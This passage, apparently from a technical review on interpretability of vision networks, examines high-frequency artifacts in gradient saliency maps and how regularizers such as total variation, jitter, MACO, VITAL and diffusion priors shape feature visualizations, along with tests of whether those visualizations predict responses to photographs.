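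VGG16, an older convolutional network, is a better test case because it downsamples only by max pooling. The gradient gained high-frequency content at each max-pooling layer, while the trained network's convolutions tended to smooth it again. When average pooling replaced max pooling, the gradient had less high-frequency content just after a pooling step than after a convolution. Max pooling with a stride of one added less high-frequency content than the usual stride of two, and a stride of four made no further difference. So skipping positions contributes to the high frequencies, as does selecting a single maximum.

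### Filtering the gradient with FORGrad

If downsampling contaminates the gradient with high frequencies, filtering them out should improve saliency maps. Muzellec and colleagues built FORGrad on this idea. It takes the Fourier transform of the gradient, removes every frequency above a cut-off σ and transforms back. The saliency method then uses the filtered gradient in place of the original.

They chose the cut-off separately for each combination of network and saliency method by trying a range of values on 1,280 ImageNet validation images and keeping the one with the highest average "faithfulness". This faithfulness is a particular score, not the general property of reflecting what a network computes. It combines two procedures. Deletion removes pixels from the image, most important first, and tracks how the probability of the class falls. Insertion adds pixels to an empty image in the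 same order and tracks how it rises. The score is the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve:

$$\sigma^* = \arg\max_\sigma \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\,\text{Insertion}(x,\sigma) - \text{Deletion}(x,\sigma)\,\big]$$

A second metric, μFidelity, blanks out random sets of pixels and measures the correlation between the drop in the prediction and the total importance the map gave to those pixels. The table shows both metrics for ResNet50 on 1,280 other images not used to choose σ.

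| Method | What it computes | Faithfulness score, before → after | μFidelity, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain saliency | Size of the gradient | 0.18 → 0.28 | 0.40 → 0.39 |
| Gradient × input | Gradient times pixel value | 0.20 → 0.26 | 0.36 → 0.36 |
| Guided backpropagation | Gradient with negative signals removed at each ReLU | 0.31 → 0.35 | 0.45 → 0.45 |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradients averaged on the way from a baseline image to the photograph | 0.24 → 0.31 | 0.39 → 0.38 |
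| SmoothGrad | Gradients averaged over noisy copies | 0.23 → 0.37 | 0.45 → 0.44 |
| SquareGrad | Squared gradients averaged over noisy copies | 0.36 → 0.36 | 0.45 → 0.46 |
| VarGrad | Variance of the gradient over noisy copies | 0.36 → 0.35 | 0.46 → 0.44 |

RISE still had the best faithfulness score, at 0.41, but took 626 seconds to explain 100 images. Filtered plain saliency took 0.89 seconds, a strong practical reason to use FORGrad.

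For most methods, filtering the gradient also worked better than filtering the finished map. SmoothGrad scored 0.37 when the gradient was filtered and 0.32 when the map was. For plain saliency, the choice made no difference.

The size of the improvement depends on what replaces the pixels the test removes. The results above used zeros. When Muzellec and colleagues used random noise instead, SmoothGrad rose only from 0.18 to 0.21, while VarGrad, which had not gained before, rose from 0.16 to 0.20. Plain saliency improved about as much as it had with zeros, from 0.17 to 0.28. Almost all of these gains came from insertion. Deletion scores stayed about the same or got slightly worse.

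Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) tested FORGrad independently in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* and reported much smaller gains. Plain saliency rose from 0.294 to 0.308 and Integrated Gradients from 0.374 to 0.407. These figures are hard to interpret because the table is labelled as results for ResNet50, but its unfiltered scores are identical to the paper's averages over four networks. Elsewhere, the paper gives unfiltered saliency on ResNet50 a score of 0.396, so if the filtered score of 0.308 is for ResNet50 alone, filtering made saliency worse.

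### Is the removed part noise?

Muzellec and colleagues conclude that the high-frequency part of the gradient carries no information and can be considered noise. Their most direct evidence is a test of the linear approximation behind saliency maps. They changed an image by ε, used the gradient to predict the new output, and compared the error of this prediction with the error when they used the gradient with its high frequencies removed. Even with a very low cut-off of 5, the error stayed close to that of the original gradient. It was clearly larger when they shuffled the gradient's entries or replaced them with zeros or random noise.

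This is good evidence that the coarse part of the gradient is informative, but weaker evidence that the fine part is uninformative, because the fine part affects the prediction only when ε contains fine detail. If a perturbation follows the sign of every gradient entry, the fine part could account for most of its effect. A filter that leaves the average prediction error unchanged may therefore remove the part of the gradient an attacker would use.

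The cut-offs are also very low. In one example with gradient × input, the best cut-off σ was 10. Muzellec and colleagues give σ in cycles per image and use 224 for an unfiltered gradient, but a row of 224 pixels can hold at most 112 cycles, so σ may be the full width of the band they kept. Either way, a cut-off of 10 keeps less than 1% of the Fourier coefficients. Such a filter would remove an accurate outline of a dog's ear along with the pooling artifacts.

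The improvement in the faithfulness score is also less surprising than it looks, because Muzellec and colleagues chose σ to maximize that score. "No filtering" was one of the options, so the score could not fall on the images used for selection. Using fresh images for the final test rules out overfitting to particular photographs, but not to the metric. The size of a gain is therefore much more informative than the fact that most methods gained something. The score can still fall on fresh images. For Integrated Gradients on ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network, it fell from 0.11 to 0.07.

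Muzellec and colleagues tested whether the faithfulness score simply favours smooth maps by scoring random maps that had nothing to do with the network. A smooth blob at a random position scored −0.018, and the same pixels scattered over the image scored 0.041, so smoothness alone gave no advantage. I would give this control real weight, but it omits the important case of a smooth blob at the centre of the image. Objects in ImageNet photographs tend to be near the middle, so such a blob might score rather well even though it has nothing to do with the network.

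On μFidelity, the scattered maps scored 0.31 and the smooth ones 0.14. Muzellec and colleagues therefore regard the metric as biased towards high frequencies, which they say is why filtering hardly changed it. This explanation is plausible, but it leaves the case for FORGrad depending mainly on one score. They also measured how much a map changes when a little random noise is added to the image. Filtering made most methods more stable, but one would expect that of smoother maps whether or not they were more accurate. RISE shows how far the metrics disagree, since on ResNet50 it had the best faithfulness score of all the methods and the worst μFidelity, 0.34.

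Fine detail can also raise the faithfulness score. Møller and colleagues trained a network, Ra-NEM, to produce maps that directly optimize the insertion and deletion curves. Its maps were often finer than those of RISE, and in one case marked the outline of a hammerhead rather than the whole head. Averaged over four networks, Ra-NEM scored 0.494 and RISE 0.422. Because Ra-NEM was trained on the score, its higher result doesn't prove that its maps are right, but it does show that a map can score well without being blurred.

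*Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* (2025) points out a related limitation of FORGrad, which uses one cut-off for every image and can only suppress high frequencies. FORGrad applies the same filter to a photograph of a zebra and one of a clear sky, even if the network relied on the zebra's stripes. Determining whether classifiers do use fine detail in photographs requires experiments on the images themselves.

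### Vision transformers

The standard vision transformer has no max pooling, and filtering helps it less. For the one Muzellec and colleagues tested, filtering raised plain saliency's score only from 0.09 to 0.10, although it raised SmoothGrad's from 0.11 to 0.17. They suggest that transformers have smoother gradients because these models lack both max pooling and striding.

Cutting an image into 16-pixel patches and applying the same linear map to each is equivalent to a convolution of width 16 and stride 16. Each pixel belongs to exactly one patch, so all pixels are covered equally, but the weights still differ between positions within a patch. If every patch received the same gradient, the gradient with respect to the pixels would repeat the same 16-by-16 pattern 14 times across an image 224 pixels wide. Its Fourier transform would have peaks only at multiples of 14 cycles per image width.

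Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, do report grid-like artifacts in the saliency maps of vision transformers and attribute them to the patches and to the way attention passes information between them. They also identify a source of instability that has nothing to do with a grid. Apart from a constant, each layer of a transformer multiplies its input *X* by an operator *L*(*X*) that itself depends on the input, such as a set of attention weights. By the product rule, the derivative has two parts:

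$$\text{derivative of } L(X)\,X \;=\; L(X) \;+\; \big(\text{change in } L \text{ as } X \text{ changes}\big)\,X$$

The second part can be large even when *L* barely varies. For example, if *x* is a single number and *L* = 1 + 0.01 sin(1000*x*), then *L* stays within 1% of 1, but its slope reaches 10. Near *x* = 1, the second part of the derivative therefore swings between about −10 and +10, while the first part stays close to 1.

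The DAVE method discards the second part and averages the first over slightly rotated or shifted copies of the image, which blurs a fixed grid but preserves patterns that move with the object. It also averages over copies with added noise. The resulting maps are cleaner and more stable, but they are computed with the transformer's attention weights held fixed. If a pixel matters mainly because it redirects attention, the maps leave out that influence.

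The amplification in this example is not specific to transformers. The derivative of sin(ω*x*) is ω cos(ω*x*), so differentiation amplifies every wave in proportion to its frequency. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) uses this to argue that every gradient-based explanation exaggerates high frequencies, with or without pooling. However, the frequencies in its theorem describe how fast the output oscillates as one pixel gets brighter, not how fast the image changes from one pixel to the next. The two could be connected, because a gradient that changes sharply with brightness may differ a lot between neighbouring pixels of slightly different brightness. But the theorem doesn't establish that connection, and it can't explain a checkerboard.

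There is still little evidence on other transformers. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) describes fine texture in gradient maps of Swin, a transformer that computes attention within small windows, and reports that the texture lines up with those windows. It presents this as a visual observation, not a measurement.

*Spec$^2$R* (2026) suggests that training matters as well as architecture. It compares DINO, a vision transformer trained without labels, with DeiT-III, which was trained on labelled images. From block to block, DINO's patch vectors followed object outlines more closely, while DeiT-III's gained high-frequency variation unrelated to those outlines. Much of the object structure in DeiT-III returned after fine-tuning only the classification head and the layers that process each patch separately. These results describe activations from the forward pass, so the input gradient may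 not show the same pattern, but an architectural cause like the one in ResNet50 would not explain the difference between the two models.

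## How regularizers change a feature visualization

Since activation maximization alone produces noise, researchers either subtract a penalty from the activation or limit which images the search can reach. With a penalty *R* of strength λ, the search becomes

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; a(x) - \lambda R(x)$$

*Feature Visualization* orders the methods by how strongly they regularize, from unregularized search to picking the photographs in a dataset that most excite the unit. Stronger regularizers give more realistic pictures, but these are also more likely to include things that only appear alongside whatever excites the unit. For example, if a unit responds only to dogs' ears, the photographs that excite it most will still show whole dogs.

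*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) treats a regularizer as an assumption about what images look like. The image $x^*$ that maximizes the activation $a(x)$ minus the penalty $\lambda R(x)$ is also the most probable image under a density proportional to $e^{a(x)}\,e^{-\lambda R(x)}$. The factor $e^{-\lambda R(x)}$ is the assumption, and for a handwritten penalty it does not depend on the network. The resulting image therefore reflects both that assumption and what the unit detects.

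### Penalizing differences between neighbouring pixels

The most direct way to suppress high-frequency patterns is to penalize differences between adjacent pixels. Total variation adds up their sizes:

$$TV(x) = \sum_{i,j} \sqrt{(x_{i+1,j}-x_{i,j})^2 + (x_{i,j+1}-x_{i,j})^2}$$

A common alternative leaves out the square root and adds up the squared differences. The table gives both penalties for rows of eight pixels whose values range from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

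| Row | Total variation | Squared differences |
|---|---|---|
| Even ramp from 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.14 |
| One edge: 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One bright pixel: 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Stripes: 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 | 7 | 7 |

Total variation and its squared version both heavily penalize one-pixel stripes. The squared version also penalizes a sharp edge seven times as much as a gradual ramp, so it blurs edges. Total variation penalizes the two equally and so preserves edges better, but it still penalizes edges somewhat and real textures such as fur heavily.

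A penalty can hide what a unit detects. The isolated-pixel neuron from the earlier sections, with the filter (−1, +1, −1), responds most to a row with one white pixel on black. That row has an activation of 1 and a total variation of 2, so with a penalty weight of λ its score is 1 − 2λ. An all-black row scores 0. If λ is above ½, the highest-scoring image is completely black.

Blurring the image after every step has a similar effect. With $G_\sigma *$ for a Gaussian blur of width σ, the update is

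$$x_{t+1} = G_\sigma * \big(x_t + \eta\,\nabla_x a(x_t)\big)$$

Baust, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Regularization to Visualize Convolutional Neural Networks*, explain that this amounts to using the squared-difference penalty. They compare it with blurring only the gradient:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\, G_\sigma * \nabla_x a(x_t)$$

Blurring the image smooths the contribution of an early step again at every later step, while blurring the gradient smooths each contribution once. Suppose that σ is one pixel and that the gradient contains the same wave, with a period of four pixels, at every step. One blur leaves 29% of the wave's amplitude. After 100 steps of gradient blurring, the image contains as much of the wave as 29 unblurred steps would have added. With image blurring, the wave never grows beyond 0.41 times what one unblurred step would add. Fine detail can therefore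 still build up under gradient blurring if it is consistently present in the gradient, but image blurring limits how strong it can become.

Baust and colleagues compared blurring the gradient with blurring the image by visualizing the "king crab" class of VGG19, a convolutional network. Blurring only the gradient gave fine details but little large-scale structure, whereas blurring the image gave both. Only the image-blurred versions also showed people in the background holding the crab, an association that the network probably learned from its training data, since many ImageNet photographs of this class show the same thing.

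Other filters preserve edges better. A bilateral filter averages a pixel mainly with neighbours of similar brightness. The Sobolev filter that Baust and colleagues propose weakens high frequencies more gradually than a Gaussian does, and they judged the resulting details to be crisper. Neither filter can separate real fine texture from an artifact with the same frequencies.

### Random shifts, rotations and scalings

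Another approach is to require that the image still excites the unit after a small random change. With τ for a transformation drawn from a set 𝒯, the goal is

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mathcal{T}}\big[a(\tau(x))\big]$$

In practice, each optimization step applies one randomly chosen transformation to the image and follows the gradient through it. Over many steps, the image moves towards patterns that produce a high activation under most of the transformations.

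Random shifts, usually called jitter, are good at removing patterns tied to the pixel grid. For example, the gradient of the isolated-pixel filter at stride 2 alternates between +1 and −2. Shifting the image by one pixel swaps the two values, so averaging over both positions gives a gradient of −½ everywhere and removes the stripes.

A single neuron that detects an isolated pixel is linear before the ReLU, so averaging over shifts is exactly the same as blurring its gradient. Jitter can therefore erase the bright centre, as the smoothing filter did in the first section. A whole channel at stride 1 doesn't have this problem because it responds to an isolated pixel at any position.

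Rotation and scaling disrupt fine patterns more than coarse ones. A rotation of one degree moves a pixel that is 100 pixels from the centre by about 1.7 pixels, which is most of a cycle for one-pixel stripes, since they repeat every two pixels. Resampling the rotated image also blurs it slightly. These transformations therefore make it harder to visualize any unit that depends on fine texture or on an exact angle, size or position, whether or not the unit responds to the same thing in photographs.

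### Why a new parameterization is not a penalty

Instead of adjusting pixels, the search can adjust the waves that make up the image. Writing $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ for the inverse Fourier transform, *z* for the numbers it adjusts and *w* for a fixed scale for each frequency, the image is

$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(w \odot z)$$

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying each entry of *z* by the matching entry of *w*. The scales in *w* are large for low frequencies and small for high ones, like the amplitudes of the waves that make up photographs. A plain gradient step in *z* changes each wave in the image in proportion to $w_k^2$. If $w_k$ is 1/*k*, a wave at frequency 50 grows 2,500 times more slowly than one at frequency 1 with an equally large gradient.

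Every image is still available, though, because no $w_k$ is zero, and every image has the same activation as before. A small example shows how this differs from a penalty. Suppose that the activation depends on the strength *u* of a coarse wave and the strength *v* of a fine one:

$$a = -(u-1)^2 - (v-1)^2$$

The best picture has both waves at full strength. The table compares a scale of 0.1 for the fine wave with a penalty of $19v^2$, with optimization starting from zero and using a step size of 0.01.

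| Steps | Coarse wave, both methods | Fine wave, rescaled | Fine wave, penalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 98% | 4% | 5% |
| 20,000 | 100% | 98% | 5% |

After 200 steps, the penalty and rescaling give similar results. The penalty has moved the optimum, so the fine wave will stay weak however long the optimization runs, while rescaling has only delayed the wave's growth. This example has a single optimum, but a deep network has many local optima, so rescaling can also change which one the search reaches.

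This technique is called preconditioning, and blurring only the gradient is another form of it. *Feature Visualization* leaves open whether preconditioning only speeds up the search or also acts as a regularizer. The pictures kept improving as the number of steps grew exponentially, which suggests the search was slow and had not converged. But with all other regularizers switched off, preconditioning still seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns. Both observations fit the example, since a search that stops early can leave out fine detail even when there is no penalty on that detail.

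The scales *w* are essential. Without them, a plain gradient step on the waves changes the image exactly as a step on the pixels would, apart from the overall step size. Zhu and Cangelosi say that optimizing in the frequency domain inherently suppresses high-frequency artifacts, but their printed algorithm has no *w*, so any improvement must come from the random transformations or from details of the code that it omits.

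Colours need similar treatment because the red, green and blue values of a pixel tend to rise and fall together in photographs. *Feature Visualization* measures these correlations in the training set and uses the Cholesky decomposition, a matrix factorization, to define three uncorrelated colour coordinates. If each pair of colours had a hypothetical correlation of 0.9 and all three had equal variance, a gradient step in the new coordinates would change brightness 28 times as fast as hue for gradients of the same size. Garish colours can still appear, but they take longer to do so.

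The full 2017 recipe combines these coordinates with random transformations. It runs for 2,560 steps with Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each coordinate, at a learning rate of 0.05. At each step, it

- pads the image by 16 pixels to avoid artifacts at the edges;
- shifts it by up to 16 pixels;
- scales it by 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 or 1.05;
- rotates it by a whole number of degrees from −5 to 5;
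- shifts it again by up to 8 pixels and crops off the padding.

Researchers still use variants of this recipe. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues visualized their concept vectors using a later implementation with its default rotation, scaling and cropping. *SALVE* (2025) describes a similar method for visualizing sparse autoencoder features, which applies random transformations and penalizes large pixel values and total variation.

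### MACO: natural magnitudes, optimized phases

The 2017 recipe works less well on newer networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023), Fel, Boissin and colleagues used the recipe's Fourier parameterization to make ten pictures for each of a vision transformer's 1,000 class logits. On average, these pictures had far more high-frequency energy than ImageNet photographs. The researchers did not see this in older networks such as VGG, and they suggest that boosting low frequencies no longer holds back high ones in very deep models.

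Their method, MACO, fixes the amount of every wave in advance. It sets the magnitudes *r* of the Fourier coefficients to their averages over ImageNet photographs and optimizes only the phases φ:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_\varphi \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[a\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi}))\big)\Big], \qquad r = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{photographs}}\big[\,|\mathcal{F}(x)|\,\big]$$

MACO optimizes an image's Fourier phases because people recognize objects mainly from them. It keeps only two random transformations: adding uniform noise of up to 0.1 to each pixel, and enlarging a random crop that covers a quarter of the image on average. It also averages the size of the pixel gradients over all 256 steps and uses the result to make the areas that mattered little transparent.

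Unlike the 2017 parameterization, MACO limits which images are possible. A row of eight pixels with the same magnitudes as the ramp in the first section can never become alternating stripes, whatever its phases, because stripes have no energy at frequencies 1 to 3. The visualization of a unit that prefers regular stripes would therefore be distorted. MACO also can't produce a plain background with one small object, because it fixes the amount of energy the image must have at each frequency.

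The constraint also doesn't guarantee a natural image. It only guarantees a natural amount of each wave, and natural magnitudes with random phases look like clouds. Fel and colleagues nevertheless claim that it keeps the pictures in the space of natural images, and *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025), which uses MACO to visualize groups of neurons, makes a similar claim.

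Fel and colleagues used three scores to compare MACO with the 2017 Fourier method and direct pixel optimization on 500 class logits per network. The plausibility score is the distance between a visualization and photographs of its class, measured in the network's own layers. FID compares the distribution of all the visualizations with that of photographs, using the features of a separate network. The transfer score is the share of visualizations that another classifier assigns to the intended class.

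| Score | Method | FlexiViT | ViT | ResNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility (lower is better) | MACO | 1,473 | 1,097 | 1,248 |
| | Fourier | 1,815 | 1,817 | 1,837 |
| | Pixels | 1,866 | 1,920 | 1,933 |
| FID (lower is better) | MACO | 231 | 242 | 313 |
| | Fourier | 250 | 258 | 318 |
| | Pixels | 247 | 269 | 346 |
| Transfer to VGG16, % | MACO | 64 | 50 | 90 |
| | Fourier | 30 | 30 | 20 |

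FlexiViT and ViT are vision transformers, and ResNetV2 is a convolutional network, for which the gain in FID is under 2%. MACO also had the higher transfer score with each of the five other classifiers. This is the most useful of the three results, because plausibility and FID scores are better for pictures that resemble photographs, and MACO copies its magnitudes from photographs. A high transfer score shows that the picture contains something several networks associate with the class, but not necessarily everything the original network responds to.

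### Did the pictures help people?

Fel and colleagues also tested whether the pictures help people predict a network's behaviour. They analysed responses from 174 participants recruited online, after excluding 17 who did significantly worse than chance. In each of 57 trials, a participant saw two copies of one photograph, each with a different part covered by a square, and guessed which copy produced the higher logit for a class. One group saw MACO pictures with the transparency mask, another saw them without it, a third saw pictures from the 2017 method, and a control group saw no visualization.

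Compared with no visualization, MACO multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.5 without the mask and 2.0 with it. Both effects were statistically significant, as was MACO's advantage over the 2017 method. The 2017 method did not differ significantly from no visualization. However, its estimated effect, calculated from the other comparisons, was to multiply the odds by about 1.3, so the results fit a small benefit better than no benefit. The vision transformer was harder to predict than either convolutional network.

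Every unit in the study stood for a named class, such as "peacock" or "broccoli", so a participant who recognized a peacock in the visualization could choose the copy that showed more of it. The result shows that MACO's pictures convey the class better, which is useful, but conveying a named class is easier than explaining an unfamiliar unit inside the network.

### The price of realism

Fel and colleagues removed the parts of MACO one after another on FlexiViT and measured the resulting target logit to see what each part contributes. The plausibility scores from this experiment are on a different scale from those above.

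| Method | Plausibility (lower is better) | FID (lower is better) | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 572 | 211 | 5.12 |
| without transparency | 618 | 208 | 5.05 |
| also without crops | 680 | 299 | 8.18 |
| also without noise | 707 | 325 | 11.7 |
| Fourier | 673 | 259 | 3.22 |
| without random transformations | 736 | 313 | 12.4 |

Removing the transparency mask hardly changed the logit, but removing the crops and noise more than doubled it. Removing the Fourier method's transformations nearly quadrupled its logit. More realistic images activated the target less, which Fel and colleagues describe as an inherent trade-off.

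The table also shows that natural magnitudes do little on their own. Without random transformations, MACO had about the same logit as the Fourier method, a slightly better plausibility score and a slightly worse FID. With transformations, MACO did better on all three measures. The benefit seems to come from combining fixed magnitudes with transformations. But MACO used two transformations and the Fourier method used ten, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the magnitudes from that of the particular transformations.

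A regularizer may remove fine detail that the network also uses in photographs, so the lost activation isn't necessarily noise. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative visualization, such as one that reveals a spurious feature, may have to depart from the spectrum of natural images and would then score worse.

In models of the brain, an image can also produce a strong response without being a typical example. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, optimized still images to increase a model's predicted response in a face-selective brain region. These images raised the predicted response about four times as much as a photograph of a face did. Bladon and Bent call such images adversarial super-stimuli rather than canonical examples.

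### Learned priors

A stronger approach is to let a second model, trained on photographs, draw the picture. A generator *G* turns a short list of numbers *z* into an image, and the search adjusts only those numbers:

$$z^* = \arg\max_z \; a(G(z)), \qquad x^* = G(z^*)$$

The generator can come from a generative adversarial network, where it learns to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. High-frequency noise mostly disappears because the generator never learned to produce it. According to *Feature Visualization*, strong generative priors also make it practical to maximize a class probability instead of a logit, and learned priors give the most photorealistic images.

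Using a generator as a regularizer makes it hard to tell which parts of the picture come from the unit. Suppose a unit responds only to black and white stripes. A generator trained on images where such stripes appear mostly on zebras will probably add legs, a head and some grass. The unit doesn't respond to any of these, but they don't lower its activation either, so the search is unlikely to remove them. A viewer could then reasonably mistake the unit for a zebra detector.

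*DEXTER* (2025) optimizes a text prompt. A diffusion model turns the prompt into a picture, the classifier computes the activations of the chosen neurons, and the gradient runs back through both models to the prompt. The loss is −*n* for a hidden neuron with activation *n* and −log *n* for a class probability *n*. Optimizing a prompt makes the result easy to describe in words. Zhou and colleagues object that many features have no convenient verbal description, so the best prompt may still produce a picture that lacks what activates the neuron.

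### VITAL: matching the activations of photographs

Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, use photographs more directly, without a generator. To visualize a class, they take 50 random training photographs of it as reference images. For a unit inside the network, they use the 50 image patches that activate it most. They then look for an image whose activations in each channel have the same distribution as those of the reference images.

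To compare the distributions, VITAL sorts the activations of each channel from smallest to largest. It does the same for each reference image and averages the sorted lists. With $A_{(i)}$ for the *i*-th smallest activation in the new image and $\bar A_{(i)}$ for the reference average, the loss for one channel with *D* positions is

$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} \big(A_{(i)}(x) - \bar A_{(i)}\big)^2$$

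The full loss sums this over several layers and adds small penalties on total variation and large pixel values. No term rewards a higher activation of the target. A picture with ten dog eyes would have too many strong activations in an eye channel, so the loss discourages the repetition common in ordinary feature visualizations. For units inside the network, VITAL also weights each activation by an estimate of how much it contributes to the target, which helps keep out irrelevant backgrounds.

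The table gives the share of class pictures that the visualized network classifies correctly, followed by the share that CLIP classifies correctly. CLIP is a separate model that matches images with text.

| Network | Own accuracy, %: Fourier / MACO / VITAL | CLIP accuracy, %: Fourier / MACO / VITAL | CLIP on photographs, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 21.3 / 29.4 / 99.9 | 6.7 / 12.9 / 66.6 | 69.1 |
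| DenseNet121 | 15.5 / 9.2 / 99.9 | 4.9 / 9.3 / 58.7 | 70.6 |
| ConvNeXt | 60.1 / 66.1 / 100.0 | 2.8 / 7.2 / 63.5 | 65.7 |
| ViT-L-16 | 25.3 / 44.3 / 99.8 | 1.7 / 3.9 / 68.2 | 64.8 |
| ViT-L-32 | 17.0 / 24.9 / 89.6 | 10.3 / 17.5 / 56.0 | 65.8 |

This comparison used the same transformations for the Fourier method and MACO, so it isolates the effect of fixed magnitudes better than the 2023 experiments did. MACO still did better than the Fourier method on four of the five networks when measured by each network's own accuracy, and on all five when measured by CLIP's accuracy.

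MACO's low scores are hard to reconcile with the earlier results. Fel and colleagues found that VGG16 recognized 90% of the MACO pictures made for a ResNetV2, yet here a ResNet50 recognized only 29% of the pictures made for it. The networks differed, and the settings clearly matter. When Görgün and colleagues raised the resolution of the MACO pictures from 224 to 1,024 pixels, ResNet50's accuracy on them fell to 2.1%. *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026), a study of tissue images, also warns that the pictures depend on the optimization settings and do not faithfully reconstruct how a network decides.

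In a study with 58 participants, people also rated VITAL's pictures higher than those of the other methods, and their free descriptions of its class pictures were closer to the true class. A second study, with 42 participants, used the same kind of task as the MACO study. For class units, participants chose correctly 100% of the time with VITAL, 93% with MACO and 90% with the Fourier method. For units inside the network, the figures were 95%, 89% and 87%. These differences are much smaller than those in the table, and the second study covered only 4 class units and 9 inner units.

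The realism of VITAL's images is weak evidence about the network because the reference photographs already show the class. Görgün and colleagues tested how much the choice of photographs matters by adding images from outside the class to the reference set for ResNet50.

| Images added from outside the class | ResNet50 accuracy, % | CLIP accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9 | 66.6 |
| 5 | 100.0 | 61.0 |
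| 10 | 99.8 | 56.2 |
| 20 | 99.9 | 47.3 |

The network was the same in every row, and only the reference photographs changed. The pictures became less recognizable to CLIP, while ResNet50 still classified almost all of them correctly. So the reference set supplies part of the visible content, and we can't use the visualized network's accuracy to detect when that content is wrong. The paper nevertheless interprets the results as a sign of stability, because the pictures remained better than those of older methods.

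The comparison with photographs is more informative for units inside the network. Görgün and colleagues measured how well the activations of 90 units separated the synthetic pictures from the 50 photographs that excited each unit most. A score of 0.5 means that the pictures and photographs excited the unit about equally. VITAL scored 0.56, the Fourier method 0.31 and MACO 0.26. The Fourier method and MACO try to maximize the activation, but their pictures usually excited the units less than the best photographs did. Regularization can therefore lower the activation so much that the search fails to maximize it.

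VITAL's pictures lose local detail, which gave a Persian cat an unrealistic structure, and complex scenes such as an ambulance are hard to interpret. For ViT-L-32, some classes, including "scorpion", don't appear clearly.

### Sampling natural images that excite a unit

Zhou and colleagues argue that searching for a single best image is part of the problem, because the most probable image can be very unlike a typical one. If every pixel varied independently around grey, for instance, the single most probable image would be plain grey, but almost every sample would be full of static. They therefore draw samples from the distribution of natural images *p*(*x*), tilted towards images that excite the unit:

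$$q(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{\beta a(x)}$$

Among all distributions with the same average activation, *q* has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from *p*. Raising β increases the average activation and moves *q* further from ordinary images.

EnergyDPS uses a diffusion model to approximate *p*. At each denoising step, the model predicts the clean image from the noisy one. EnergyDPS computes the unit's activation on that prediction and shifts the noisy image slightly along the gradient of the activation. This gradient guides the diffusion model directly, without a text prompt.

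Zhou and colleagues tested EnergyDPS on 100 features from DINOv3, a recent vision model. They tuned each method until its pictures activated the feature about as strongly as the photographs that activate it most. Four people who did not know which method had made which pictures rated, from 1 to 4, how clearly each set of four pictures showed a shared concept. EnergyDPS averaged 2.92, against 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for DiffExplainer, which optimizes a text prompt as *DEXTER* does. EnergyDPS also scored better on automatic measures of image quality, but it uses a diffusion model trained on photographs, which gives it an advantage on those measures.

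Matching the activations makes this a fairer comparison than most. It also avoids the trade-off in Fel and colleagues' ablation, because photographs already reach the chosen activation level, which shows that realistic images can produce it. The test can't show what happens above that level. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a natural-image prior may miss unnatural evidence that the model uses.

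A simple way to check how much content a regularizer supplies is to visualize an untrained network. *Fantastic Features and Where to Find Them* (2025) includes visualizations of a vision transformer with random weights to test whether the patterns come from learned representations. This control would be especially useful for methods such as VITAL and EnergyDPS. If they produced convincing animals for a network that had learned nothing, the animals would have to come from the reference photographs or the diffusion model.

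## Whether feature visualizations describe the response to natural images

People use feature visualizations mainly to learn what a unit does when the network processes photographs. A good visualization should therefore help them predict how the unit will respond to a new photograph, but a realistic-looking one doesn't necessarily do so. Researchers have tested whether visualizations help with this prediction, both on networks and on people, and the results have been rather disappointing. Most of the tests used the 2017 recipe from the previous section.

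### Following a visualization through the layers

If a network processes a visualization of the "cat" logit the way it processes a photograph of a cat, both images should activate many of the same units in the layers before the logit, such as those for paws and ears. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) used this expectation as a sanity check in *Don't trust your eyes*. Failing such a check counts against a method, but passing it doesn't prove the method reliable. Geirhos and colleagues visualized units in the last layer of Inception-V1 (also called GoogLeNet) because each of these units stands for a known class.

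The check had four steps:

1. They chose ten ImageNet classes at random and made ten visualizations of each.
2. They ran the visualizations and a set of photographs through the network and recorded the activations in 138 layers and sublayers. They left out photographs that the network misclassified.
3. For a pair of images, they ranked all the activations in a layer by size and computed the correlation between the two rankings.
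4. They averaged these correlations over pairs of photographs from the same class ($r_{\text{same}}$), pairs of photographs from different classes ($r_{\text{diff}}$), and pairs made up of a photograph and a visualization of its class ($r_{\text{vis}}$).

They then put the result for each layer on a common scale:

$$s = \frac{r_{\text{vis}} - r_{\text{diff}}}{r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{diff}}}$$

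A cat visualization scores 1 if it resembles cat photographs as much as they resemble one another, and 0 if it resembles them no more than a photograph of a pizza does.

The score stayed near 0 through about the first two thirds of the layers. It rose only in the last third, where some increase is unavoidable because the optimization raises the activation of the class unit itself. Two other similarity measures showed the same pattern.

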